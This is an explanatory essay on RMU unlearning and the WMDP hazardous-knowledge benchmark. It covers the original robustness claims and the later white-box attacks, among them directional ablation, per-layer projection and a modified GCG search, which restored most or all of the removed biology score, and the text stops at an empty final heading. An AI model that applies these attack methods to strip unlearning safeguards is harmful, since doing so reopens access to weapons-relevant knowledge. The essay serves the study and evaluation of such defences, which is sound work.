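# RMU unlearning on the WMDP benchmark: how its robustness was claimed and how it was broken

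## What WMDP measures and how recovered knowledge is scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers first pursued it in response to privacy law in Europe and California, and most early methods erased single records or facts. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit), the data company Scale AI and a large group of academics applied it to knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of such knowledge, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), and a method for removing it, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains a model so that its internal processing is scrambled on hazardous text and unchanged on other text. Li, Pan and colleagues reported that neither simple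 classifiers reading the model's internal state nor an automated search for jailbreaks could recover the knowledge, although further training on hacking-related text restored the cybersecurity score. Within months other researchers had restored most or all of the lost score.

### Why developers wanted more than refusal

Developers usually guard against misuse with refusal training, in which they train a model on examples until it declines harmful requests. The model still has the knowledge, though, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) can bring it out. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a second safeguard, reasoning that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has. The discussion under *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a July 2024 research note by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, compares refusal to a classifier placed in front of the model.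 Anyone who fools the classifier can get at all the model's knowledge, whereas unlearning is supposed to act on the knowledge itself.

Developers could instead filter dangerous text out of the training data. Li and colleagues objected that users can put the information back by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small extra dataset and which some companies sell as a service. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before deploying it. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation, and they said it did not solve the problem for models whose weights anyone can download.

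Unlearning also hurts legitimate users, because much of this knowledge is dual-use. Security teams, for example, need to understand attacks about as well as attackers do. Li and colleagues therefore suggested serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users such as virologists and security professionals.

### The questions

WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The table gives the size of each part and the scores that Li and colleagues measured, before any unlearning, for OpenAI's GPT-4 and for Zephyr-7B, a small open model that most of the later dispute concerns.

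| Subset | Questions | Zephyr-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 63.7% | 82.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 44.0% | 55.3% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 45.8% | 64.7% |

A public list of questions about how to make a weapon would itself be dangerous, so each WMDP question covers a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazardous knowledge. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to creating new ones, and a model that loses knowledge of the first should lose much of its knowledge of the second. In chemistry, the question writers stayed near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. In cybersecurity, they asked about the parts of an attack tool, preferring parts with mainly offensive uses.

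Li and colleagues chose topics by first sketching how an attack would unfold. The biology questions follow an attack from idea through design, construction and testing to release, and cover subjects such as dual-use virology and the history of bioweapons programmes. The cybersecurity questions follow four stages of an intrusion. About 1,240 of the 1,987 cover the second stage, finding a weakness and building something to exploit it, because the researchers thought this was often the hardest step and the one where language models might help most.

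Experts removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. Li and colleagues kept the 122 rejected biology questions private and used them to test whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge of the same sort. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, which is decent evidence that they are. But this evidence comes from one model and one unlearning method, and the private questions have the same format as the public ones, so it cannot show that the score tracks anyone's ability to carry out an attack.

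Li et al. ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity. They doubted that the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry knowledge would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Researchers still use WMDP. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning technique, notes that WMDP's material overlaps heavily with what language models learn in ordinary training, so researchers can start from an off-the-shelf model. Some other unlearning tests use invented facts, which researchers must teach the model before removing them.

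### How a model gets its score

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or fragment of a word, that might come next. To score WMDP, a program shows the model a question with its four options and compares only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer.

The program records a choice even if the model is unlikely to write that letter. The model might put nearly all its probability on the start of a refusal, or on a line break. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which broke RMU in several ways, adopted this rule to detect knowledge that a refusal would hide. The rule matters for RMU because an RMU-treated model tends to write gibberish when a prompt touches on a hazardous subject, so its written replies could not be scored.

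Researchers pair WMDP with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, to check whether unlearning has damaged the model's other abilities. A low WMDP score alone could mean that the model has become worse at everything. Damage to one subject barely changes the MMLU average, so Li and colleagues also reported separate scores for the subjects closest to the removed material, including virology and computer security.

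### What happens inside the model, and who can reach it

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about Zephyr's size). The vectors it computes along the way are its activations. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, which every later layer can use. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) describes two kinds of component that write to the stream: attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and MLPs, which process each token separately and seem to store most of the facts.

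Unlearning methods need a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is text on which the model should behave as before. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted 24,453 documents in it in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering dangerous text out of training data. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for passages by keyword, had a language model rate each from 0 to 10 for offensive technical content, and kept those that scored 9 or higher. Neither forget set contains the WMDP questions themselves, so a method has to generalise to them from papers and code.

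Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set for RMU. They had also collected general biology papers and ordinary programming text for this purpose, but RMU worked better with a retain set far from the hazardous topics, because training on closely related text tended to restore the knowledge RMU had just removed. They released the biology and programming sets for others to use.

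The last distinction is between black-box and white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's text and perhaps its token probabilities. An attacker with white-box access can also read the model's activations, alter them while it runs, or change its weights, the numbers learned in training. RMU's designers had black-box attackers in mind. Łucki and colleagues assumed white-box access, plus a copy of the model from before unlearning or an equivalent one. They acknowledged the mismatch, but justified it because white-box tests reveal whether knowledge is still in the weights, and because powerful models with downloadable weights were becoming common.

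### The recovered share

An attack on an unlearned model produces a third score, to set beside the original model's and the unlearned model's. The recovered share expresses it as a fraction of what unlearning took away:

recovered share = (score after attack − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

Łucki and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after RMU. An attack that removes a single direction from the unlearned model's activations raised the score to 54.2%, recovering 24.3 of the 34.5 points lost, or about 70%. Arditi and Chughtai, who devised the attack, had reported that it recovered about 71%.

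A share of 0% means that the attack recovered none of the score lost to unlearning, and 100% means that it restored the original score. The share can slightly exceed 100% if the attacked model outscores the original. Unlike raw point gains, shares account for how much each model lost to unlearning. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small 2026 study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reports that the same kind of attack raised an RMU-treated model from 28.0% to 53.9%. That gain of 25.9 points is larger than in the Zephyr example, but the original Llama model scored 73.2%, so the share is only 57%.

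Correcting for lucky guesses doesn't change the recovered share. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so a model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives about 53%, 7% and 39% for the three Zephyr scores, and the recovered share computed from those is again 70%. Any correction that shifts and scales all three scores in the same way leaves the share unchanged.

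Noise is a more serious problem, especially in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 32.5 points in biology but only 15.8 in cybersecurity, where the original model scored lower to begin with. A one-point error in the score after an attack therefore changes the recovered share by about 3 percentage points in biology and about 6 in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues gave this volatility as their reason for reporting mainly biology results.

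### What a letter leaves out

The recovered share measures how often the model ranks the right letter first, which it can do without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. If the score after an attack in the Zephyr example were 46%, the recovered share would be (46 − 29.9) / 34.5, or about 47%, though the longest-option rule uses no biology. Attacks don't necessarily work this way, but one that only restored a model's skill at multiple-choice tests could look like a partial recovery of dangerous knowledge.

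To address this, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions and discarded every item that all three still answered correctly, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also made a set of 1,076 questions scored by the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length, so the model never sees the options together. Few of the 2024 results on RMU include such a check, so I would be somewhat suspicious of a biology share below about one half.

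There are hints of the same trouble in cybersecurity. In one set of questions that Sondej and Yang examined, the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 cases where an attack had raised accuracy and in 1 of the other 7, though these samples are very small. In another case, the correct option nearly restated the name of the software setting that the question was about. They also distinguish recognising an answer on a list from recalling it unprompted. Some training objectives they tried stopped a model from producing the harmful answer but left it able to pick that answer from four options.

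Knowing the correct option, rather than guessing it, does not mean a model can give a usable answer. Li and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to combine facts into the steps of an attack, and that the test does not show whether the model would help anyone in practice. Many of the biology questions also come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so memorising sentences may raise a score as much as understanding the subject does.

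The 2026 Llama study examined the text that the attacked models wrote. For the RMU-treated model, the author sampled questions whose answers had changed after the attack and sorted the replies by hand. In 40% the written reasoning supported the correct choice. In 23% the letter was right but the reasoning did not support it, and in 37% the reasoning contradicted the choice or made no sense. The samples were small, and the last figure is weak evidence about the attack's effect. On questions that the RMU-treated model had answered correctly all along, 37% of replies had the same fault, compared with roughly 7% for the original Llama model. Łucki and colleagues saw something similar after one of their own attacks, when the model conversed normally but made confident errors on WMDP questions.

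A low WMDP score may not mean that an RMU-treated model lacks the knowledge. Li and colleagues argued that it probably does, which is reasonable for a model that processes the question normally and picks the wrong letter. An RMU-treated model doesn't process the question normally. If its activations are scrambled by the time they reach the last layers, its choice among the four letters will be close to random whether or not the facts are still in its weights. Taking the most probable letter as the answer gets past a refusal, but it doesn't correct for scrambled activations.

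## The first robustness claims and the tests behind them

A low WMDP score can mean that a model has lost its knowledge or only that it can no longer use it, and Li and colleagues ran tests to tell these apart. They tested linear probes and adversarial attacks in one experiment each, and concluded that the unlearned knowledge "cannot be recovered by linear probes or adversarial attacks". Adversarial attacks are inputs optimised to make a model misbehave. They also tried fine-tuning, which did recover the knowledge.

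### What the claim covered

One of the main reasons Li and colleagues gave for unlearning was that unlearned knowledge could not be recovered. They claimed to have achieved this with varying confidence. In the heading over their jailbreak results, they wrote that unlearning "is Robust to Adversarial Attacks", but in the text below it they called the same results "a signal". In the announcement on the Center for AI Safety's website, they wrote without qualification that their method "removes hazardous knowledge".

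The method in that announcement was CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). One version of the paper describes CUT and another describes RMU. The benchmark has 4,157 questions in the CUT version and 3,668 in the version that Li and colleagues published at ICML, a machine learning conference. Both methods change a model's activations on hazardous text and penalise any change on other text, but CUT pushes the activations in a direction that is supposed to be meaningful, while RMU scrambles them. To find CUT's direction, the researchers used two short prompts to tell the original model that it was a novice in a hazardous subject and then that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones.

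Both copies assume a black-box attacker who reaches the model through an API and sees at most its tokens and their logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities). The tests were harsher than this threat model required in that probes need activations and GCG needs gradients, and an API customer has access to neither.

Łucki and colleagues later judged unlearning by a stricter standard, under which it fails if any method recovers a significant part of the score, either without changing the weights or after training on data that has little to do with the hazardous subject. The standard is demanding, but it fits the words "cannot be recovered", which cover every attack of the kinds named. One working attack is therefore enough to refute the claim, and a failed attack supports it only to the extent that the attack was a good attempt.

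### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain some piece of information, in this case the letter of the right answer. Take the vector of activations h that the model computes for a question at some layer. The probe turns it into four scores,

s = Wh + b,

where W is a grid of numbers with one row for each letter and b holds four constants, and it picks the letter with the highest score. Researchers train the probe by adjusting W and b on questions whose answers they know, and they leave the language model itself unchanged. All a probe can do is add up the entries of h with fixed weights. If it answers new questions well, the language model must have done most of the work of finding the answer.

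Probing a model's internal activations can expose knowledge that never reaches the output. A model that declines to answer a multiple-choice question might still have computed the right letter. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. For both subjects and both models, the probes did only slightly better than random guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU changes the model enough to prevent recall, rather than hiding the information superficially.

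The probes had to be tested on questions they were not trained on. Each activation vector in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 entries, while half of the 1,273 biology questions is only about 640, so a probe could fit all its training answers perfectly even if the vectors held no relevant information. On 640 new questions, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The best of several dozen layers will therefore usually score a little above 25% by luck, so a result slightly better than random is about what one would expect if the activations did not encode the answer letters.

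Passing the probing test distinguished RMU from weaker methods. Łucki and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes extracted knowledge from an unlearned model at about the same rate as from the original.

The conclusion about recall is harder to accept. The facts could still be in the weights even if a probe can't find them, because a probe reads only the model's activations. Scrambling those activations can make the probe fail, just as it makes the model fail to choose the right answer from four letters. Most of the weights were almost certainly unchanged. Li and colleagues found that they could calculate their training objective at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, mainly in the MLPs, leaving all other layers as they were.

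The probe scores may also be suspiciously low. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option scores 46% in biology. A probe trained on half the questions could learn this cue if the activations carried it in a readable form. Scores near 25% suggest that they did not, and that the unlearned model no longer clearly represented even crude features of the question. This is an inference from two separate studies, and a probe might have missed the cue in the original model too. Still, the low scores fit a model that can't process hazardous questions at all better than one that has lost some knowledge of biology.

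### The GCG search

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) automates the search for a jailbreak. In outline, the attacker adds a string of extra tokens to a request and chooses the opening words of a compliant reply as a target. The search then looks for the string that makes the target most likely, which means making the loss

−log p(target | request + string)

as small as possible. Tokens are separate symbols, so the search can't adjust them gradually. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would lower the loss, tries out a sample of them, keeps the best one and starts again. Each round is one step. The resulting string usually looks like nonsense to a human reader, but once a model has begun a reply with compliant words it tends to carry on.

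Li and colleagues took one question from the biology set and one from the cybersecurity set and reworded them slightly so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG needs a target several tokens long, so they dropped the four answer options and let the model write freely. They then ran GCG on both the original and unlearned models.

The attack succeeded against the original model on both prompts in under 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The versions of the paper that describe CUT and RMU report the same figures.

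Running the search on the original model was a useful control because it showed that the search could succeed on these prompts. But Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative, and two prompts are very few. An attack that succeeds on half of all prompts will fail on two in a row a quarter of the time. Because the model wrote free text, there is also no score after the attack, so the recovered share can't be calculated. The searches covered only Yi-34B, while most of the later attacks are on Zephyr-7B.

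The search may also have faced a different problem in each model. The original model could write a good answer but refused to, so GCG only had to get it past the refusal. The unlearned model produced broken text instead of refusing, so a search for a compliant opening would have had to repair the scrambled activations first. The failure after 2,500 steps shows that this search couldn't make the model coherent on those prompts, but it is little evidence of what the model would have written if it had been coherent.

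The gibberish deserved more attention than it got. If CUT had cleanly removed a subject, one would expect the model to write fluent but vague or wrong sentences about it, as a novice might. CUT was even designed to push models towards a novice's activations. It also did little general damage, lowering Yi-34B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, only from 7.65 to 7.11. A model that writes normally on most subjects but breaks down on hazardous ones must still be able to tell them apart. Łucki and colleagues later used this point to build a modified GCG, which aimed to keep the model from recognising the hazardous subject and recovered much of the WMDP score.

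### The fine-tuning test and other caveats

In the RMU version of their paper, Li and colleagues wrote that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". This is hard to reconcile with the CUT version, where they conclude from probes that the method does not merely mask the information. Critics later made an argument similar to the RMU remark. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, for instance, attributes much of the effect to flooding the residual stream with junk. Li and colleagues also warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning, and suggested that open-ended conversation might be a better test for future models.

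Li and colleagues' clearest negative result concerns fine-tuning. To see what would happen if a developer released an unlearned model's weights, they trained an unlearned model on cybersecurity text until its loss stopped changing. They used Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, because Zephyr's training as a chat assistant made it hard to fine-tune on plain, unlabelled text. The model regained its performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. They showed the recovery in a graph and gave no scores in the text, and the RMU version of the paper still uses the graph from the initial release of the benchmark and the method. They concluded that unlearning does not reduce the risk from models with public weights.

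The CUT copy is inconsistent about which text they trained on. The main description names the cybersecurity retain set, which is ordinary programming text, while the graph's caption names the forget set. Łucki and colleagues understood the experiment as fine-tuning on the whole forget set, which is the more likely reading. If so, the result is ambiguous, because the forget set contains the hazardous material and the model may have relearned it. Recovery after training on ordinary programming text would have been much more damaging to the robustness claim, since that text could not have taught the model the missing answers.

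General biology and programming text had tended to undo RMU during the unlearning itself, which was already a hint that harmless text could reverse it. Li and colleagues treated this as a practical problem with choosing data. It could also have raised the question of how little training an attacker would need to undo RMU, which other researchers took up within months.

Li and colleagues' threat model covers fine-tuning only when the developer can apply unlearning afterward. A company that hosts its own model can do this after a customer fine-tunes it, but a developer cannot do it to weights that someone has downloaded. They wrote that someone with the weights could trivially put the information back, and that if open models reached the abilities of closed ones, the risk would "remain unaddressed by this work". They still saw some benefit in unlearning open models before release, since it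 would at least stop people from misusing a model exactly as they had downloaded it.

These concessions are a fair answer to some of the later criticism, since Li and colleagues had already reported that a downloaded model could relearn the material. They are a weaker defense of the claim about probes and adversarial attacks, which has no such limit. Li and colleagues supported that claim with white-box tests, so other white-box tests can count against it.

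### A second way of reading the layers

Łucki and colleagues checked the probe result with the logit lens. A language model produces its output by converting the residual stream vector after the last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this conversion to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. They then scored WMDP at every layer in the usual way, taking the highest-scoring of the four answer letters as the model's answer.

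A probe learns its own way of reading the activations, so it can find information stored in an unusual form, but it needs training on an answer key and may pick up patterns in the questions. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn anything from the key, but it will miss an answer that the earlier layers represent in a form the final conversion can't decode.

Łucki and colleagues used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B published by the Center for AI Safety, so this was also an independent check on RMU. They compared that model with two they trained from Zephyr-7B themselves. They trained one with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), another unlearning method, which trains the model away from the hazardous answers. They trained the other with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a common form of safety training, to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table gives each model's biology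 scores for its normal output and for the best layer under the lens, along with the recovered share calculated from them.

| Model | Normal output | Logit lens, best layer | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.4% | 66.2% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 26% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 48.2% | 56% |

In the original model, the lens could recover correct answers from layer 19 of 32 onwards. In the RMU model, its accuracy stayed close to random guessing at every layer. The 1.9-point gain at the best layer is small enough to be noise, especially since it is the highest of many layers. Łucki and colleagues give the lens's best accuracy on the DPO model as 56% in their discussion and 48.2% in their results table, but either way the lens recovered far more from that model than from the RMU model.

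In the DPO model, the lens often found the correct letter partway through the layers, before the model moved away from it. This is the pattern left when a model works out an answer and then hides it. The lens found very little of this in the RMU model, and Łucki and colleagues accepted that RMU removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does. They noted that this agreed with the original probing. Li and colleagues had measured correctly, and RMU did differ from refusal on this test.

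Yet the same RMU model was the easiest of the three to restore with most of the other attacks Łucki and colleagues tried. Probes and the logit lens read the model's activations while RMU is disrupting them, so they can't recover the answer. The more successful attacks first changed the activations or the weights so that the model could process the question again, and then asked it for the answer.

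## Removing the injected direction from the activations (from July 2024)

Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai found a way to change an RMU model's activations so that it could process hazardous questions again. They published it on 23 July 2024 in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note on a few days of experiments. They tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, a single model trained to lose hazardous knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with the original Zephyr-7B.

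### A jump at layer 8

RMU's training objective suggests where to look. Before training starts, Li and colleagues draw a random vector u of length 1 and keep it fixed. On hazardous text, training then minimises

forget loss = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) is the activation of token t at a chosen layer and the constant c sets the length of the target vector. A second term, with its own weight, penalises any departure from the original model's activations on the retain set. For Zephyr-7B they chose layer 7. They had already given up on steering towards a meaningful direction, because they found that CUT, their earlier method, worked by making the activations longer, and a random target of the same length did just as well. In their view, later layers have trouble processing activations that have grown so much.

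Arditi and Chughtai ran a few hazardous prompts through both models and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The two models differed sharply from the start of layer 8 onwards, and the length of the RMU model's activations jumped at the same point. The start of layer 8 is the output of layer 7, which is where RMU's objective would be expected to cause a change. They concluded that, roughly, RMU makes the model add a large random vector, which they called "junk", to the residual stream when the context is hazardous and leave the stream unchanged otherwise.

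Other researchers' measurements fit this picture. Li and colleagues had plotted activation lengths for Yi-34B during RMU training. The lengths on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 steps, while those on ordinary biology and programming text stayed close to the original model's. Łucki and colleagues later compared the activations of tokens within a single hazardous prompt at layer 7 of the RMU version of Zephyr. From the first hazardous word onwards, nearly all the tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one another, as expected if a large shared vector dominated each of them. The original model showed no such pattern.

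RMU's training objective is to replace the activation of every hazardous token with c·u, the same vector each time, rather than to add c·u to it. If this fully succeeded, no information about the question would remain after layer 7, and no later edit could recover it. But RMU changes only the MLPs in layers 5 to 7, and their output is added to a residual stream that already holds everything the earlier layers wrote. To leave only c·u in the stream, the MLPs would have to cancel all of that exactly. Adding a large constant is much easier, and the success of the attack suggests that the MLPs learned to do roughly this.

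### Estimating the direction and projecting it out

To estimate the junk, Arditi and Chughtai took the difference between the two models' mean activations on hazardous prompts:

d = mean(RMU model's activations) − mean(original model's activations).

The vector d is the average difference between the RMU model's activations and the original model's. If RMU always adds the same junk vector to the original activation, d is exactly that vector. Differences that vary from prompt to prompt mostly average out. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector r. The July 2024 analysis computed r separately for biology and cybersecurity, because each subject had its own junk direction, and removed both directions at once.

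The removal is a projection. For an activation x, the dot product x·r (multiply matching entries and add up the results) measures how far x extends along r. Directional ablation replaces x with

x − (x·r)r,

which has no component along r at all.

Suppose that activations had only two entries, that the original model's activation was (2, 1), and that the junk was 10 times the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8). The RMU model's activation is then (8, 9). Its length is about 12, against 2.2 for the original. Its dot product with r is 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 12, so the projection gives

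(8, 9) − 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The projection removes the junk, but it also removes the part of the original activation that lay along r. Applying the same projection to (2, 1) also gives (0.8, −0.6). This is a serious loss in two dimensions, but Zephyr-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, so losing one or two directions usually matters little.

Someone with white-box access can apply the projection at every layer while the model runs, or edit the weights once so that no layer can write along r. Either change is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. Any regained knowledge must come from the unlearned model's own weights, although part of a higher WMDP score could still reflect restored skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

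### A shallow part and a deep part

With the injected direction ablated, the RMU model wrote coherent sentences on hazardous subjects again. Its activations also moved most of the way back to the original model's, in both direction and length. But ablation didn't always recover the original's knowledge. For example, when prompted for a specific, well-documented mutation, the original Zephyr-7B named it, the RMU model produced blank lines, and the ablated model wrote fluently that no such mutation was known.

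On WMDP, Arditi and Chughtai recovered about 71% of the lost biology score and about 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. The biology figure is firmer because the cybersecurity recovery was only about 7 points.

They took the results as evidence of two mechanisms. In the shallow one, the injected direction dominates the residual stream and makes the model incoherent, and an attacker can undo this by removing the direction. They attributed the unrecovered part of the lost score to a deeper mechanism, which keeps the knowledge inaccessible even after the direction is removed.

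Arditi and Chughtai offered a hypothesis about the deep part, though their preliminary experiments to test it were inconclusive. Each neuron in an MLP has an input vector, which determines when it fires, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it does. RMU's code adjusts only the output vectors. Neurons that fire on hazardous text would therefore still fire, but training would have shifted their outputs towards the junk direction. Anything useful those neurons had contributed on hazardous questions, such as a fact, would be lost.

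The arithmetic of projection makes the simplest form of the hypothesis harder to sustain. Suppose training only added some amount k of the junk direction r to a neuron's output vector w, so that it became w + kr. Projecting out r gives w − (w·r)r, the same result as projecting r out of the original w, so removing the junk would restore nearly everything the neuron used to write. For there to be a deep part, training must also have changed the output vectors in other directions. Alternatively, some of the score could have gone unrecovered because a single estimated direction per subject missed some of the junk.

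### Replies from the benchmark's side

In a comment under Arditi and Chughtai's post, a WMDP co-author explained that the paper had focused on models that a company hosts and lets customers fine-tune. "Through that lens, we only examined probing and GCG in the paper", the co-author wrote, welcoming tests against a broader set of adversaries. The co-author also mentioned another researcher's finding that fine-tuning on a little unrelated text could restore WMDP performance.

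The same commenter was no longer sure that RMU should count as unlearning, and wondered whether it was closer to a robust kind of refusal. They suggested the term "circuit breaking", from a follow-up project that extended RMU to a wider range of harms. The experiments give this doubt some support. An RMU model behaves as though it first detects a hazardous subject and then disrupts its own processing, so much of its protection, like that of refusal, depends on detection. Unlike a polite refusal, which leaves the model's processing intact, RMU continues to disrupt it through the rest of the reply.

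A later comment from the WMDP side pointed out that the original paper had acknowledged the weakness to white-box attacks and demonstrated it in a figure. The figure demonstrates it only for fine-tuning, in a test by Li and colleagues where the model might have relearned the material. It doesn't show that subtracting a fixed direction, which adds no new information, could restore most of the biology score. Another comment linked to a project on safeguards that would survive tampering with a model's weights.

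### The ETH Zurich and Princeton comparison

In September 2024 Łucki and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton released a broader white-box study of the same RMU model. They tried the logit lens, directional ablation, an adapted prompt attack, fine-tuning and deleting selected weights. They also ran these attacks on their NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B to see whether unlearning was harder to undo than ordinary refusal training.

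NPO and DPO need questions and answers, but the WMDP forget and retain sets contain only papers and code. Łucki and colleagues therefore had an OpenAI model write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each set. For DPO, they used one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred response to each hazardous question and the correct answer as the rejected response. They reversed the preference for harmless questions so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve its skill as an assistant.

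NPO uses only the answers that the model should stop giving. Let ρ be the probability that the model in training assigns to such an answer, divided by the probability that the original model assigns to it. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β),

where β is a positive constant. The loss shrinks towards zero as ρ does, so the training pressure fades once an answer has become very unlikely. Gradient ascent, the cruder method that NPO generalises, keeps pushing the probability down without limit and tends to wreck the model. Even so, plain NPO damaged Zephyr-7B badly in early trials, and Łucki and colleagues had to add a term that rewards correct answers on harmless material.

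The comparison is slightly uneven because NPO and DPO reduced the model's general performance more than RMU did, before any attack. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.1%, while NPO lowered it to 52.1% and DPO to 49.7%. Łucki and colleagues had also made only a limited search for good training settings. Some of what the NPO and DPO models failed to recover may therefore have been lost to general damage.

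### A direction for every layer

Earlier in 2024, Arditi and other researchers had shown that a single direction in the activations controls whether a chat model refuses a request on safety grounds. Łucki and colleagues looked for a similar direction in unlearned models, but let it differ from layer to layer. They ran the original and unlearned models on the generated hazardous questions and took the difference between the two models' mean activations after each of the 32 layers. They then projected out each layer's direction while the unlearned model answered WMDP, without changing its weights.

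The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the biology questions and 58.1% on MMLU. The table gives the unlearned models' scores before and after the attack.

| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Recovered share | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 101% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 45% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 50.7% | 62% | 49.7% | 46.7% |

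The RMU model ended 0.3 points above the original, a difference of about four questions out of 1,273. The result also held when Łucki and colleagues put the questions in Zephyr's usual chat format, where the RMU model went from 31.7% to 63.0%, against 63.5% for the original. In cybersecurity it rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, against 42.6% for the original. That recovered about 93% of the lost accuracy, whereas Arditi and Chughtai had reported 45%.

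RMU was the easiest of the three to undo this way, though it had looked the strongest under the logit lens. The other two rows are less clear. The attack lowered the NPO model's MMLU score by 6.5 points, so the projection damaged general ability while raising the biology score. The final biology score of 45.1% is also slightly below the 46% that anyone can get by always choosing the longest option, so it is weak evidence that any biology knowledge came back. The DPO figure is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 56.1% for what seems to be the same experiment. Łucki and colleagues take NPO's better resistance as a sign of deeper unlearning, but concede that their version of NPO does more damage to the model's other abilities.

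Łucki and colleagues then applied the projection at only some of the layers. For RMU, removing the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7, the only ones that training had changed, recovered all of the lost score. Removing the direction at layer 7 alone raised the score to 56.7%, which recovered about 78% of the loss. For NPO and DPO, removing the direction at a single layer never raised the score above about 38%. The researchers concluded that every layer of a language model can detect dangerous input to some extent, and NPO and DPO seem to have spread their effect across many layers.

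### What is left of the deep part

Arditi and Chughtai had inferred a deep mechanism from the share of the score that their attack failed to recover. But an attack that recovers part of the score sets only a lower bound on what the model retains, and a better attack can raise that bound. Łucki and colleagues reported 54.2% for the earlier single-direction attack, which left about 10 points attributed to the deep mechanism. The per-layer version recovered the full biology score, including those 10 points, on the same model and without changing the weights.

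The most likely reason for the gain is that RMU changed three layers, and each adds its own junk. Layers 6 and 7 process layer 5's output, so any junk from layer 5 distorts what they compute. A direction measured after layer 7 captures the average combined result, but it needn't match the junk in the stream after layer 5 or layer 6. Removing the right direction at each stage stops the distortion before it builds up. The experiment with layer 7 alone fits this account, since it recovered about as much as the single-direction attack did. Better estimates of the directions may also explain some of the gain, because Łucki and colleagues used many generated questions, while Arditi and Chughtai used only the last token of each prompt in a small set.

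The result is also evidence against the neuron hypothesis. If RMU had destroyed the useful output of neurons that handle hazardous biology, a projection could not have rebuilt it. Perhaps those neurons mattered little, or perhaps training added junk to their output and left the rest nearly intact. In either case, whatever Zephyr-7B needed to score 64% on the biology questions was still in the weights of the RMU model. The attack's WMDP score doesn't measure whether the ablated model gives the same answers as the original in free conversation.

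### Doing without the original model

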